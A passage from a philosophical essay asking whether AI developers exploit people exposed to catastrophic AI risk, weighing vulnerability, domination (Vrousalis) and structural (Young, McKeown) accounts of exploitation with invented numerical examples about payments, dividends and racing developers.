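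It is more doubtful that the people exposed to risk depend on one particular supplier. There are several developers, and governments can also protect people, insofar as they can make a developer stop. But having several suppliers doesn't always prevent exploitation. Vrousalis imagines a woman stuck in a pit. Two rival rescuers each offer to pull her out if she agrees to work for them for life, one for $2 a day and the other for $1. She accepts the $2 offer, and he thinks her rescuer still exploits her.

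With AI, extra developers may make things worse. The woman in the pit needs only one decent rescuer, but a person exposed to five AI projects needs all five to be careful. Each developer is therefore almost the only source of protection against its own systems, at least until it releases them. No developer is the only source of protection against AI in general, and none could provide it alone.

Developers have some discretion. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they can stop when they want to. But they face the competitive pressure that Marks described. If stopping lets someone more careless take the lead, a developer has discretion over its own conduct but much less over the total danger. I don't think this is much of a defense, since competition makes restraint harder but not impossible. A butcher whose rivals all use crooked scales can still use honest ones. Vrousalis also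 argues, against Goodin, that exploitation doesn't require discretion, because the idea of being forced to exploit someone isn't contradictory.

Even if all four conditions hold, they show only that a developer could exploit people. To actually exploit them, it must also gain by using their weakness, and the comparison with employers is weaker on this point. An employer benefits from a worker's poverty because it makes her accept a lower wage. A developer gains nothing from people being easy to kill, and would probably make more money if they couldn't be killed.

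The developer does benefit from people's inability to refuse. In the worked case, an exposed person with a veto would want at least 10 before letting the project go ahead, and some people would refuse any sum. A developer that pays everyone 30 still gains from never having to face those refusals. This is the best argument that the developer uses people's weakness. But an airport also depends on nobody nearby having a personal veto, and few people would say that every airport exploits its neighbours. To distinguish the two cases, the vulnerability theorist has to say either that developers fail in a duty to protect people, or that people ought to have a veto as a defence against a risk of this size.

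### Surgeons, sweatshops and gamblers

The most common objection is that the vulnerability account condemns innocent people, such as a surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, she is the only surgeon in a remote region and makes a good living from patients like a man with cancer who would give her everything he owns. Vrousalis also quotes Richard Miller's complaint that Wood's view implies that oncologists and personal trainers are morally shady.

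The surgeon meets all four of Goodin's conditions, but Goodin holds that those conditions only make exploitation possible. She has a duty to protect the patient, and she fulfills it by operating for a modest fee. If she demanded his house, she would be attacking the interests she is supposed to protect. Goodin can therefore distinguish the modest fee from the ruinous one, although a critic will suspect that the distinction partly depends on an idea of a fair price.

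The surgeon is a harder case for Wood, because she does earn her living from other people's illnesses. He could say that treating an illness is different from using it as leverage. That seems right to me, but it means that profiting from weakness is not degrading in itself, and Wood then has to explain when it is. Vrousalis thinks the missing element is domination.

This does little to defend AI developers, because they create the risk to which they expose people, whereas the surgeon didn't cause the cancer. If she had poisoned the town's water and then sold the cure, charging a modest fee wouldn't excuse her.

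Goodin's idea that exploitation is a failure to protect faces another objection. It seems possible to protect people by exploiting them. Imagine that a killer is hunting a woman, and the only safe place is a guarded factory. The owner lets her in on condition that she works fourteen hours a day for almost nothing. He protects her from the killer, but he also seems to be exploiting her.

Goodin could reply that the woman is vulnerable to both the killer and the owner, and that the owner protects her from the killer while taking advantage of his own power over her. This reply works if the owner could have sheltered her on better terms. If he couldn't, because paying her more would have bankrupted him, the charge of exploitation looks much weaker. Sample makes a similar allowance in her own theory. She counts neglecting people's basic needs as one way of exploiting them, except when no mutually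 beneficial deal could meet those needs.

Developers sometimes similarly argue in their defence that the world is safer if careful companies build powerful AI before careless ones do. Even if this is true, a developer could be protecting people from its rivals while exposing them to more danger from its own systems than necessary. It would also have to show that it couldn't have offered the same protection with less risk.

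Ferguson has a different worry, about people who make themselves vulnerable on purpose. A driver going home in a storm can take a long, safe road or a short, muddy one on which he has a 50 percent chance of getting stuck. He takes the muddy road because he knows that a farmer there would be obliged to rescue him without making a profit. If the farmer charges for the rescue, she exploits his vulnerability, but if she doesn't, he has exploited her sense of duty. Ferguson, who published a version of the argument in *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015), concludes that a duty to protect people however they got into trouble is either self-defeating or fails to account for an obvious case of exploitation.

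This is a good objection to Goodin's duty in its unlimited form. But the people AI developers expose to risk didn't choose that risk, unlike someone who chooses the muddy road. Goodin could give up the claim that the source of a vulnerability never matters, let the duty lapse for people who gamble deliberately, and still have grounds to criticise developers.

Hallie Liberto (2014), in *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause*, asks which vulnerabilities matter for exploitation. She argues that Valdman's test, whether someone can reasonably refuse an offer, is too narrow, and that Wertheimer's is too broad. She keeps a vulnerability condition but rebuilds it using the feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye's account of oppression. Frye compared oppression to a birdcage, in which no single wire would hold the bird but the wires together do.

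If the relevant vulnerability has to resemble oppression, the people AI developers expose to risk don't clearly have it. A risk of extinction threatens everyone, including billionaires and presidents, whatever group they belong to. Liberto didn't consider this case, and one could answer that an inescapable danger confines people enough even without social barriers. But a theorist who says that developers exploit the vulnerable should be able to explain why a billionaire counts as vulnerable.

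### Whether payment can discharge the duty

A passage by Goodin, quoted in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, a blog post on global responsibility, suggests that sharing gains fairly can't release the stronger party from its duty to protect the weaker one. He writes that the stronger party's responsibilities "both precede and constrain any bargain" between the two. For example, a lifeguard who gives every swimmer $30 must still watch the pool.

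Ferguson's reading of Goodin is more favorable to developers. On this reading, harm is a loss of welfare, so protecting people means keeping their welfare as high as possible. Each exposed person gains 20 in expectation under the equal division, so if expected welfare is all that matters, paying her looks like a way of protecting her. But Goodin also thinks we must protect people's vital interests whatever theory of welfare we hold. Life is surely one of those interests, and money is a poor substitute for it.

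The difference matters when a precaution costs more than it saves. Suppose the developer could cut the risk in the worked case from 1 percent to 0.1 percent by spending 15 per exposed person. The expected loss would fall by only 9, from 10 to 1, so the surplus would shrink from 40 to 34, and an equal split would give each side 17 instead of 20. Someone who cares only about dividing the gains fairly would skip the precaution and pay people the extra 3. On Goodin's view, the developer may have to take the precaution anyway, because its duty is to keep people alive.

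A defender of payment will object that requiring the precaution makes people worse off by their own judgment, since the example assumes that each of them would rather have the extra 3. If so, perhaps they could release the developer from part of its duty, as a patient can choose for herself to turn down a treatment. But a developer that skips the precaution and sends everyone 3 has made that choice for them instead of leaving it to them.

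## Exploitation as enrichment through domination

A developer that skips a precaution and sends everyone 3 instead has power over the people it pays, and they have none over it. The domination account defines exploitation as enriching oneself by dominating others, so this imbalance matters more than the size of the payment. Nicholas Vrousalis set out this view in 2013 against two other Marxists, John Roemer and G. A. Cohen, who attributed exploitation to unjust distributions of property. If he is right, people can exploit one another even when property is justly distributed.

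### Vulnerability, power and disrespect

Vrousalis distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability. People are absolutely vulnerable when they face a substantial risk of a significant loss, like the villagers under the volcano. They are relationally vulnerable only if someone else has power over them, like the people in the pit once a man with a rope stands above it. In general, A exploits B when A uses B's vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to get a net benefit from B.

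A need not intend this. Suppose a poor man has to sell an expensive coat to buy food, and a buyer who mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire offers very little for it. The poor man accepts because he is hungry. Vrousalis thinks the buyer has exploited him without knowing it.

Vrousalis then narrows the theory to economic exploitation, partly because some vulnerability, such as that between lovers, is worth keeping. Economic vulnerability comes from a person's position in production, which depends on who effectively controls labour, land and machines. If A owns the only well and B needs water, B is economically vulnerable to A.

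Philosophers often say that A has power over B only if A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise have done. Vrousalis thinks this is too strict, because B might have done the same thing anyway, for a different reason. Power over someone is economic when it comes from controlling more resources than they do, so economic power runs in only one direction. Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, with roughly equal fortunes, have no economic power over each other, though the very rich can have it over the merely rich. People can also take advantage of power without exercising it. A playground bully does this when other children give him what he wants before he raises a fist.

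Having power over someone doesn't always mean dominating them. Parents, for example, can have power over their children without dominating them. Vrousalis thinks A dominates B if, within a systematic relationship, A takes advantage of power over B in a way that disrespects B. He offers this as a sufficient condition for domination, not a complete definition. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit instead defines domination by focusing on whether power is unchecked.

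To test whether A's act disrespects B, imagine A offering the reasons behind it as a justification to everyone concerned. The act respects B if A could do this without having cause for shame or guilt. A doctor can easily tell a patient, "I'm prescribing this because it will help you," but it is harder to imagine a rescuer telling the man in the pit, "I'm charging you a million euros because you can't get out."

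### From exploitation to domination

On Vrousalis's definition, A economically exploits B when A uses B's economic vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to appropriate B's labour or what it produces. If B works for twelve hours and A takes goods that took seven of those hours to make, A has appropriated seven hours of B's labour. This isn't enough for exploitation, since someone who freely gives presents also hands over labour without return. Vrousalis's argument that economic exploiters dominate their victims goes like this:

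1. A economically exploits B, and so uses B's economic vulnerability to appropriate B's labour.
2. Appropriating someone's labour is a way of getting richer, so A uses B's economic vulnerability to enrich himself.
3. Using someone's economic vulnerability means taking advantage of one's power over them.
4. Using someone's economic vulnerability to enrich oneself is disrespectful to them.
5. Therefore, A takes disrespectful advantage of his power over B.
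6. Therefore, A dominates B.

The claim about disrespect is the argument's main moral premise, and Vrousalis defends it only with examples. He says that, like most substantive moral claims, it has no direct proof. His examples include Zola's *Germinal*, Dickens's *Oliver Twist* and David Lynch's film *The Elephant Man*. He thinks these stories appal us because they show people treating the weak as opportunities to get rich. But they also contain much hunger and cruelty, so it isn't clear how much of our reaction is to the enrichment. Someone who thinks a considerate employer can profit from a worker's lack of savings without disrespecting her will reject the fourth step, and the argument fails without it.

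The conclusion may also seem implausible for individual employers, since a worker can often leave one for another. Vrousalis answers with a case about three thugs who could beat a man up together, though none could do it alone. One thug threatens him with the gang, takes his money and runs off without sharing it. That thug dominates the man by using the gang's power, and Vrousalis thinks an individual employer similarly uses the power of employers as a class. The comparison requires members of the class to have common interests and some way of keeping one another in line. Vrousalis thinks the state does this for capitalists. Rival AI developers may have no equivalent, so one can't assume that each has the power of the whole group.

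### Exploitation without injustice or force

Vrousalis calls the case of B in the pit Rescuer. B may have got there without suffering any injustice. Perhaps B turned down cheap insurance against falling into pits. Vrousalis suggests that the pit might be the bottom of a huge vanilla ice cream cone, which B reached by eating all the ice cream. If exploitation requires undeserved disadvantage, as Roemer and Cohen thought, then A isn't exploiting B, but Vrousalis thinks A obviously is.

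In Ant and Grasshopper, Ant works all summer while Grasshopper sings. When winter comes, Grasshopper needs shelter, which Ant could provide at no cost. The numbers represent how well each of them does:

| Ant's choice | Ant | Grasshopper |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Offer shelter in return for a sweatshop contract | 12 | 2 |
| Offer free shelter | 10 | 3 |

Vrousalis thinks that even people who believe Ant has no duty to help should agree that the sweatshop is worse than free shelter. But Grasshopper's predicament is Grasshopper's own fault, so a theory on which only undeserved disadvantage is objectionable can't distinguish between the two. It also couldn't explain what is wrong with exploitation in a society where hard-working people saved up, became employers and hired everyone else on sweatshop terms.

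Vrousalis concludes that "there can be fair exploitings". He means that exploitation can occur even if the parties came by their positions fairly, but the terms of the deal may still be unfair. In the sweatshop example, Ant gets two of the three units of gain. In the rescue example, the rescuer charges far more than anyone could in a competitive market. Wertheimer could therefore call both deals unfair without asking who deserved to be in trouble. The examples work well against Roemer's version of the fairness account but don't refute other versions.

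Vrousalis also gives a variant that comes closer to refuting those. In it, free shelter would raise Grasshopper only to 2, the same as the sweatshop would. A rule that first helps the worst-off person as much as possible, and then the next worst-off, recommends the sweatshop, since Ant gets 12 instead of 10 and Grasshopper loses nothing. Vrousalis finds this counterintuitive because he thinks exploitation injures people's status, whatever it does to their share. Other readers may find the variant less troubling than the original, since Grasshopper does equally well either way.

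In a case Vrousalis calls Two Plots, the owner of the more productive plot hires a man who could live decently off his own land. Vrousalis agrees with Roemer that the owner exploits this man, and uses the case to show that exploitation doesn't require force. Force isn't sufficient for exploitation either. A welfare state forces healthy taxpayers to support disabled people, but no one thinks disabled people exploit taxpayers.

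Basic Income is a variation on Two Plots. Suppose each man's land yields 10 units of goods if he does nothing. (The numbers are invented, since Vrousalis uses algebra.) A offers to work two hours on his own land and give B the 10 units he produces. In return, B agrees to work twelve hours on A's land, produce 100 units and keep 1 of them.

| | Hours worked | Goods if nobody works | Goods after the deal |
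|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 99 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 11 |

Vrousalis stipulates that B's gain is enough to make up for the effort. Since B could have had 10 for doing nothing, B resembles someone with a guaranteed income who takes a job for a little extra. Vrousalis argues that if Two Plots is exploitative, this case is too, and so thinks a universal basic income would not usually be enough to end exploitation.

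The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the worker in Two Plots has just found a slightly better way to spend his day. Calling him vulnerable is also strange, since he can turn the job down and still live decently. Vrousalis replies that economic vulnerability requires only that the other party own substantially more, so a person can be vulnerable without being poor.

Skillman (2018), in *Asset Inequality, Economic Vulnerability and Relational Exploitation*, revised Vrousalis's account and used a matching and bargaining model to define economic vulnerability and exploitation precisely. In models of this general type, people meet potential partners and bargain over terms, and a person who loses more from delay gets a worse deal. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a classic bargaining model in 1982. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each refusal causes a delay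 that makes it worth less to both. If the sum keeps a fraction *e* of its value to an employer after each delay, and a fraction *w* to a worker, an employer who proposes first gets a share of

(1 − *w*) / (1 − *ew*).

If *e* is 0.9 but *w* is only 0.5 because the worker's rent is due, the employer gets about 91 percent. If the worker could wait as easily as the employer, so that *w* was also 0.9, the employer would get about 53 percent.

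This illustrates how having less money can put someone in a weak position even if nobody forces her to do anything. Skillman's precise conditions also make it easier to compare Vrousalis's theory with those of Marx and Roemer. But no bargaining model can show that using such an advantage is disrespectful, the claim Vrousalis most needs to defend.

### Roemer's objection

Roemer's early definition of exploitation required dominance, but he later dropped that requirement. He distinguished the domination involved in enforcing private property from the domination of workers by bosses. He argued that a complaint about enforcing property is really about who owns what, and that a complaint about bosses does not cover exploitation between people who never share a workplace.

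In Roemer's example, Friday and Robinson each need to produce enough to live on. Without trade, Robinson, who has plenty of capital, would work for eight hours, and Friday, who has little, would work for sixteen. When they trade finished goods, with no wages or loans, Robinson works for four hours and Friday for twelve. Roemer thinks Robinson exploits Friday without being his boss.

Vrousalis agrees that this is exploitation but thinks it is also domination. Roemer himself wrote that Robinson can use his wealth "as leverage" to get Friday to work for him. Vrousalis thinks that profiting from that leverage is a third form of domination, which Roemer overlooked. Roemer also thought that power over others disappears under perfect competition. Vrousalis replies that people who own no means of production must still work for someone who does, however many employers compete to hire them.

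Neither Roemer nor Vrousalis discusses benefit-sharing, but the case of Friday and Robinson is an unusually good test of it. Trade saves each man four hours, so they split the gains equally, as the developer does when it pays 30. Roemer and Vrousalis both say that Robinson still exploits Friday. Their verdict counts against the idea that an equal split of the gains is enough to prevent exploitation. But we can't tell from this case whether the exploitation comes from unjust property or from domination, because Friday's shortage of capital also gives Robinson leverage over him.

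Vrousalis separates domination from unjust property with the case of identical twins who have equal bargaining power and agree to toss a coin, with the loser becoming the winner's slave for life. Their property was fairly distributed and they had equal chances, but one twin ends up dominating the other. A defender of Roemer could rightly say that we don't need a theory of exploitation to condemn slavery, but the case still shows that domination can arise without unjust property.

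### Arneson's criticism

Richard Arneson thinks exploitation is always about unfairness, and in 2016 he criticised Vrousalis and Wood together as defenders of a domination account. Vrousalis (2016) replied in the article *Exploitation as Domination*, a title he later reused for a book. He argued that his view differed from Wood's, and that Arneson's fairness view missed real cases of exploitation and made the concept trivial.

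Vrousalis's difference from Wood matters in the case of Arneson's surgeon. Wood finds it hard to excuse her modest fees, but Vrousalis can say that she doesn't treat her patients as servants. He adds that we would need to know more about their circumstances to be sure.

In Arneson's own version of Ant and Grasshopper, Grasshopper starts at 2 and Ant at 3. Ant sells Grasshopper provisions at a very high price, which leaves Grasshopper at 3 and Ant at 12. Arneson sees nothing wrong with this, because Ant still has less than he deserves relative to Grasshopper. Vrousalis thinks this excuses predators merely because they were prudent.

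Vrousalis's reply to another of Arneson's cases is less convincing. While a woman is unemployed, her husband insists on watching horror and action films. Then she gets a good job, he loses his steady income, and she makes him sit through romantic comedies. Arneson thinks this restores fairness and doesn't exploit him. Vrousalis compares it to an arrangement in which two people take turns being each other's slave on Mondays and Tuesdays. The comparison seems far-fetched, because Arneson describes a hard bargain about films, and Vrousalis himself says that it matters whether one partner can threaten the other with a beating. If a salary is enough to make the wife a dominator, a lot of ordinary haggling is domination too.

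Arneson also argues that people can exploit others without having power over them. For example, some farmers might keep watch at night while others enjoy the protection but refuse to help. Vrousalis thinks the shirkers act unfairly but don't exploit anyone. He changes his verdict if bandits mainly harm people on the edge of the village and only those people keep watch. The shirkers then have power over neighbours with more to lose, and may be using it to get free protection.

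This dispute is partly about the word "exploitation". Vrousalis suggests that Arneson could keep it for unfairness, and that everyone could call profiting from domination "shmexploitation" instead. Under either name, the question remains whether using power over others for profit is wrong even when the terms are fair, and people exposed to AI risks have more reason to care about that than about which word philosophers choose.

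### The dividend of servitude

By 2019 Vrousalis had replaced the imagined conversation with a theory about people's reasons. He now says that A dominates B by getting B to treat A's power as a reason to do what A wants. An armed robber does this when his victim hands over a wallet because of the gun. A doctor also has power over a patient, but when things go well, the patient takes the medicine because it works. Exploitation is the benefit A gets from domination, which Vrousalis calls "a dividend of servitude". If the robber changes his mind and lowers the gun, he has dominated his victim but hasn't exploited him, because he gained nothing.

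Vrousalis also holds that economic exploitation requires an unequal exchange of labour. The exploiter receives more labour, through the goods he consumes, than he gives, and the victim receives less than she gives. Suppose a billionaire offers someone on the median wage $1 million to sleep with him. Vrousalis estimates that $70 corresponds to about an hour of average American labour, so $1 million represents around 14,000 hours. The person who accepts therefore receives more labour than she gives. Vrousalis thinks the billionaire dominates her but may not exploit her, unless he made the money by exploiting other people. His general definition of exploitation has no labour requirement and could cover buying someone's kidney. This broader definition matters for AI because most of the people exposed to its risks do no work for developers.

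Freedom also became more important to the theory. In 2013 Vrousalis denied that domination is a form of unfreedom, since someone can gain options and still be under another person's domination. But in a 2018 survey he classed domination accounts as freedom-based. *Exploitation as Domination* (Vrousalis 2022) argues that complaints about exploitation are fundamentally about "who serves whom and why", and that capital is a monetary title to control over other people's capacity to work.

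*Exploitation and Domination in Application* (Barn, 2023) explains the book's central principle, the Non-Servitude Proviso. When people have to cooperate under a division of labour, no one should have unilateral control over anyone else's capacity to work, unless some special justification applies. Control is unilateral if A decides what B does at work, how hard or for how long, and B has no such control over A. Vrousalis offers three possible arguments for the principle. One appeals to Kant's idea of a right to external freedom, another to the republican objection to arbitrary power, and the third to people's need for others to treat their intentions as reasons. He doesn't claim that they fully justify the principle, but they improve on the moral case he made in 2013, which rested on examples.

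Barn's main objection concerns commercial surrogacy. Vrousalis thinks clients exploit a surrogate because they control her reproductive capacity and benefit from her labour. Barn points out that an infertile couple can have a child this way only if a fertile woman agrees to carry it. By Vrousalis's reasoning, the couple's plans are subject to the will of women willing to be surrogates. A surrogate who charges then appears to be exploiting the couple, a conclusion Barn considers perverse. Vrousalis could reply that the surrogate does the labour, but Barn finds his notion of one-way labour flow nebulous. The objection applies to other exchanges too, because each side usually controls something the other wants. Without a clear way to tell who is dominating whom, the theory could identify the wrong party as the exploiter.

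### What an AI dividend would leave unchanged

Vrousalis doubts that payments can end exploitation, and Barn quotes an example from the book that shows why. In it, someone lives on omelettes in a society where other people own all the eggs, so she can cook only with their permission. Giving her a bigger share of the omelettes would feed her better, but she would still need permission to make one. Sharing out the eggs would help more, but if someone else owned the kitchen, she would still need permission to cook.

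Vrousalis doesn't apply the example to AI, but it fits the current proposals well. A cash dividend would be like sharing out the omelettes, and giving everyone a share of the chips and data centres would be like sharing out the eggs. Even then, developers might still own the kitchen, in that they might still decide what to train and when to release it. The voting shares in Sanders's bill would give the public some control over those decisions, unlike a payment or stock without votes.

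Even for people with jobs, a small dividend would do little to reduce unequal exchange. Suppose a woman works 2,000 hours a year for $50,000. At Vrousalis's $70 an hour, her wages represent about 714 hours of average labour, so she gives about 1,286 more hours than she receives. A $1,000 dividend would reduce that gap by about 14 hours.

A dividend of about $90,000 would close it. By the 2019 definition, her employer would then no longer be exploiting her. Vrousalis discusses a poor woman whom a rich man hires as his servant for life, on terms so generous that she receives more labour than she gives. Vrousalis says the master doesn't exploit her, but if he dominates her, the feature that makes exploitation wrong is still there. So on this theory, a large enough payment could end the exploitation without ending the domination that made it wrong.

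Defenders of a basic income reply, with good reason, that someone who gets $90,000 a year for doing nothing can quit whenever she likes, so it is hard to see her as anyone's servant. Vrousalis's verdict on Basic Income suggests that she might still be one, because her employer owns so much more than she does. People who find that implausible may think a generous guaranteed income does much more for freedom than he allows.

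Public ownership might not prevent exploitation either. In 2013 Vrousalis warned that people who control technical knowledge can exploit those who lack it, even after capitalism ends. He wasn't writing about AI, but his warning could apply to it, since a public that owned every AI developer could still depend on a few engineers who understood the systems.

In a review of Vrousalis's *Exploitation as Domination*, Schaff (2025) calls the book a fresh take on Marx's concept of exploitation, which was the starting point for analytical Marxism. That movement applied the methods of analytic philosophy and social science to Marx's concerns and rejected orthodox ideas about alienation. In her review, Cicerchia (2023) notes that Vrousalis brings alienation back as a possible result of servitude. She is also glad that he brings the debate back to capitalism, after years in which philosophers discussed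 sweatshops, surrogates and organ donors without criticising the system as a whole.

Cicerchia also welcomes his argument that workers in rich countries don't necessarily exploit workers in poor ones. They may benefit from other people's exploitation, but they don't control those people's work. The same reasoning would apply to an American who receives an AI dividend while people in Lagos bear the risk and get nothing, since she benefits from the developer's power without having it herself.

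Cicerchia's main complaint is about politics. Vrousalis argues that basic income, widespread property ownership, market socialism and economic democracy would each fail to eliminate exploitation. He proposes a hybrid of the last two, in which the public controls investment and socialist firms still use some markets. Cicerchia asks "How? By whom?" and thinks the book needs an account of class conflict to explain why working people would fight for this system and how they might get it. Anyone who uses the theory against AI developers faces the same difficulty, since most of the people exposed to the risk don't share a workplace and can't strike against a company they don't work for.

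## Exploitation as a product of social structure

On the domination account, exploitation requires someone who dominates. This is hard to apply when several developers are racing one another, because each can say, perhaps truthfully, that the others would carry on if it stopped. The structural account traces exploitation to social rules and positions that let one group gain from constraining another. There need not be a single culprit, and everyone in the group that gains may be following the rules.

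### Young on the transfer of energies

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave an influential version of this view in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). Marx had described capitalists living off the labour of workers. Young kept his idea that exploitation is a continuing relation between groups, but thought it also occurred between groups divided by sex and race. A wife who cooks, cleans and raises the children, for example, leaves her husband free to build a career, and he gets most of the income and status that follow. He may be kind and never have driven a hard bargain with her. Young describes exploitation as social processes that bring about "a transfer of energies from one group to another" and so produce unequal distributions (quoted in Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026).

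Young thought redistributing goods couldn't end the transfer, because it is ongoing. Suppose the state gave every such wife $10,000 on New Year's Day and nobody changed who did the housework. By December her work would again have advanced his career instead of hers. So Young wanted to change the division of labour and the way institutions make decisions.

Young didn't write about AI developers, and it is hard to say what energies most of the people exposed to risk transfer to them. Many have written things that ended up in training data, but a farmer who has never been online faces the same risk of extinction and has contributed nothing. Branford and Kraft paraphrase Young's definition more broadly, as a pattern that turns the burdens, risks and energies of some people into benefits for others. This would include the farmer, although bearing a risk isn't much like handing over labour. A mine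 owner gets the coal that the miner digs, whereas a developer benefits from the farmer's 1 percent chance of death only by not having to cover his loss. In the worked case, a payment of 30 is three times the expected loss, so in money terms the exposed no longer transfer anything to the developer.

Young could still object that the developer makes all the decisions, but she would call that a different injustice from exploitation. She used "domination" for shutting people out of decisions and "oppression", which includes exploitation, for social processes that stop people from developing and expressing themselves. So an exposed person who receives 30 might be dominated, in Young's sense, without being exploited. Vrousalis, who defines exploitation as a gain from domination, doesn't separate the two in this way.

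### Injustice without a culprit

Young's later work fits people exposed to AI risk better, although exploitation is less central to it. The main example in her last book, the posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), is Sandy, a single mother of two who works in a mall and has to move when her landlord sells the building. Rents near her job have risen, cheaper places are a long commute away, and she ends up close to homelessness. Perhaps nobody has treated her badly. The landlord, the other renters and the property companies have all pursued their own interests within the law.

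Young calls this structural injustice. It exists when social processes systematically threaten large groups with domination, or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while letting others dominate or giving them many opportunities. A race that endangers billions while making a few companies rich seems to qualify. But Young considers Sandy's case unjust whether or not anyone is exploiting her, so one could accept that people exposed to the risk suffer a structural injustice and still deny that developers exploit them.

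Young thought that blame suits wrongs that we can trace to someone in particular. For structural injustice she proposed a shared responsibility to work with others for change, which falls on everyone whose actions help to keep the process going. She gave four grounds for deciding who should do what:

- power, or how much influence someone has over the process
- privilege, or how much they gain from it
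- interest, or how much they stand to gain from changing it
- collective ability, or whether they already belong to an organised group that could act

In the clothing industry, for example, the big brands have the most power, shoppers have the privilege of cheap clothes, sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in change, and unions and student groups have the collective ability to push for it. With AI, developers have a lot of power and privilege. The people exposed to risk have the strongest interest in change, so Young's view gives them some responsibility too, which seems a little like asking people in danger to organise their own rescue. Young accepted this for sweatshop workers, partly because outsiders who act without them may misjudge what they need.

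AI also fits Young's account awkwardly because its developers can be identified. In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Jude Browne argues that untraceability could be treated as the defining feature of structural injustice. Sandy's troubles come from the choices of hundreds of thousands of renters, buyers, employers and landlords, and nobody could work out which of them caused which part. But only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems, and their executives approve the training. If one of these systems caused a disaster, it would probably be easy to find out who built it. On Browne's strict reading, much of what developers do to the people they expose to risk may be an ordinary wrong by identifiable people. Young's kind of responsibility, which assigns no blame, would then be too lenient.

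### McKeown on who could change things

The political theorist Maeve McKeown keeps Young's focus on groups but brings powerful agents back into the analysis. In *Global Structural Exploitation* (McKeown, 2016), she starts with women who migrate from poor countries to work as maids and carers in rich ones. In 2010 there were 52.6 million domestic workers in the world, 19 million more than in the mid-1990s. Asking whether each woman's employer pays her fairly wouldn't explain why so many women leave home to do this work. McKeown defines structural exploitation as the forced transfer of the productive powers of socially inferior groups to the advantage of socially superior ones. She writes "productive powers" instead of "productive labour" to include unpaid work at home, which Marx's theory tends to miss.

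McKeown doesn't think her definition replaces the others. She suspects that exploitation is a family of related wrongs with no common core, so a theory of global labour markets needn't also explain what is wrong with charging $30 for a snow shovel. That seems sensible, but it means her definition may not cover the people AI developers expose to risk. A risk of extinction falls on the socially superior as well, and billionaires were already a problem for the idea that vulnerability must resemble oppression. Her definition better fits the people who write and label data for AI companies, whose pay, as Branford and Kraft note, is often low and unstable.

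In her chapter in Browne and McKeown's collection, which is more useful here, McKeown objects to Young's claim that social structures exist only in people's actions. She argues that a landlord has power over Sandy before either of them does anything, because property law gives it to him. His position also gives him interests, such as an interest in high rents, but it doesn't determine what he does. He can charge less than the market allows if he accepts the lost income, and Sandy can campaign for tenants' rights if she risks a bad reference. Powerful people are usually freer to act against their interests than people like Sandy are.

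McKeown uses this difference in power to divide structural injustice into three kinds:

| Kind | The unjust outcome | Can anyone powerful remedy it? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Nobody intends or can foresee it | No | Possibly climate change |
| Avoidable | People can foresee it | Yes, but they fail to | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | Powerful agents intend it because they benefit | Yes, but they keep it going | Sweatshop labour |

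Young treated housing as though it belonged in the first row. McKeown moves it to the second because remedies exist. Between 2005 and 2008, for instance, a programme in the South Bronx gave legal aid to families facing eviction and prevented it in 86 percent of cases. Sweatshops go in the third row because clothing companies lobby to keep labour cheap. The classification affects blame. Young thought that participants in structural injustice share a responsibility without being at fault, whereas McKeown holds powerful agents morally responsible if they perpetuate an injustice deliberately or could alleviate it and don't.

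### How third parties uphold power

A landlord couldn't evict anyone without courts and police. McKeown borrows an account of this dependence from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, who gives the example of a teacher grading a student. The student works hard for a good grade because parents, universities and employers care about grades. If they stopped caring, the teacher would lose most of her power, even though she hadn't changed. Wartenberg calls such a group of supporters a social alignment.

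Vrousalis has a similar idea, which he calls structural domination. It involves a dominator, a dominated person, and "regulators", the third parties or social norms that help uphold the dominator's power. Suppose a wife runs away from a violent husband, and her neighbours bring her back because they think a wife belongs at home. Even if the neighbours gain nothing and the husband never asked them to do it, his power over her depends partly on what they do.

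This account helps with a problem in applying the three thugs case to AI, since that case assumed that a class can keep its members in line. Rival developers don't have to cooperate to have power over the people they expose to risk. It is enough that they share supporters: investors who fund them, chip companies that supply them, courts that protect their property, and governments that let them train what they like. But counting every supporter as part of the domination takes in a very large number of people, including anyone with a chatbot subscription. Vrousalis can reply that supporters aren't necessarily exploiters, since the neighbours who return the wife don't live off her work.

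Wartenberg's account also suggests how people exposed to AI risk might resist. Sandy could ask the people who support her landlord's power to withdraw their support, or join a tenants' union that can threaten a rent strike. She might also find housing elsewhere, such as from the state, and stop needing him. People exposed to an extinction risk have no such alternative, because they can't move out of its reach. They would have to persuade the developers' supporters to withdraw their support, or organise a group strong enough to resist.

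### If every developer would lose by slowing down

Suppose that two rival developers run the project from the worked case, which yields 50 per exposed person before any payment. Each can go fast or slow. If they go at the same pace, they split the yield equally, and if only one goes fast, it takes 45. A fast developer adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and a slow one adds 0.1. (These figures are as imaginary as the originals.)

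| Pace | First developer gets | Second developer gets | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to each exposed person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 25 | 25 | 0.2% | 2 |
| First fast, second slow | 45 | 5 | 0.6% | 6 |
| Both fast | 25 | 25 | 1% | 10 |

Each developer gets 20 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast, and each gets 25, the same as if both had gone slowly, but the expected loss to each exposed person rises from 2 to 10.

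Both developers profit from the project, but neither gains from their race or the extra loss of 8 it causes. Customers may get better systems sooner, which the table leaves out. Apart from that possible benefit, 8 of the 10 units of expected loss enrich nobody, so a theory that looks for a transfer from victims to exploiters will overlook most of the danger in this example.

Each developer still gains 25 from a project that endangers people who never agreed to it. Does it exploit them if it would lose its place by slowing down? In *Anonymous exploitation*, the philosopher Gabriel Wollner (2019) argues that groups can exploit even if they aren't organised enough to count as agents, and that exploitation can also be structural. He rejects the assumption, shared by most theories, that an exploiter chooses to take advantage of someone. His view allows that a social position can press whoever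 holds it to take unfair advantage. McKeown's chapter describes such pressure on capitalists, who experience the need to maximise profits almost as a law they must obey.

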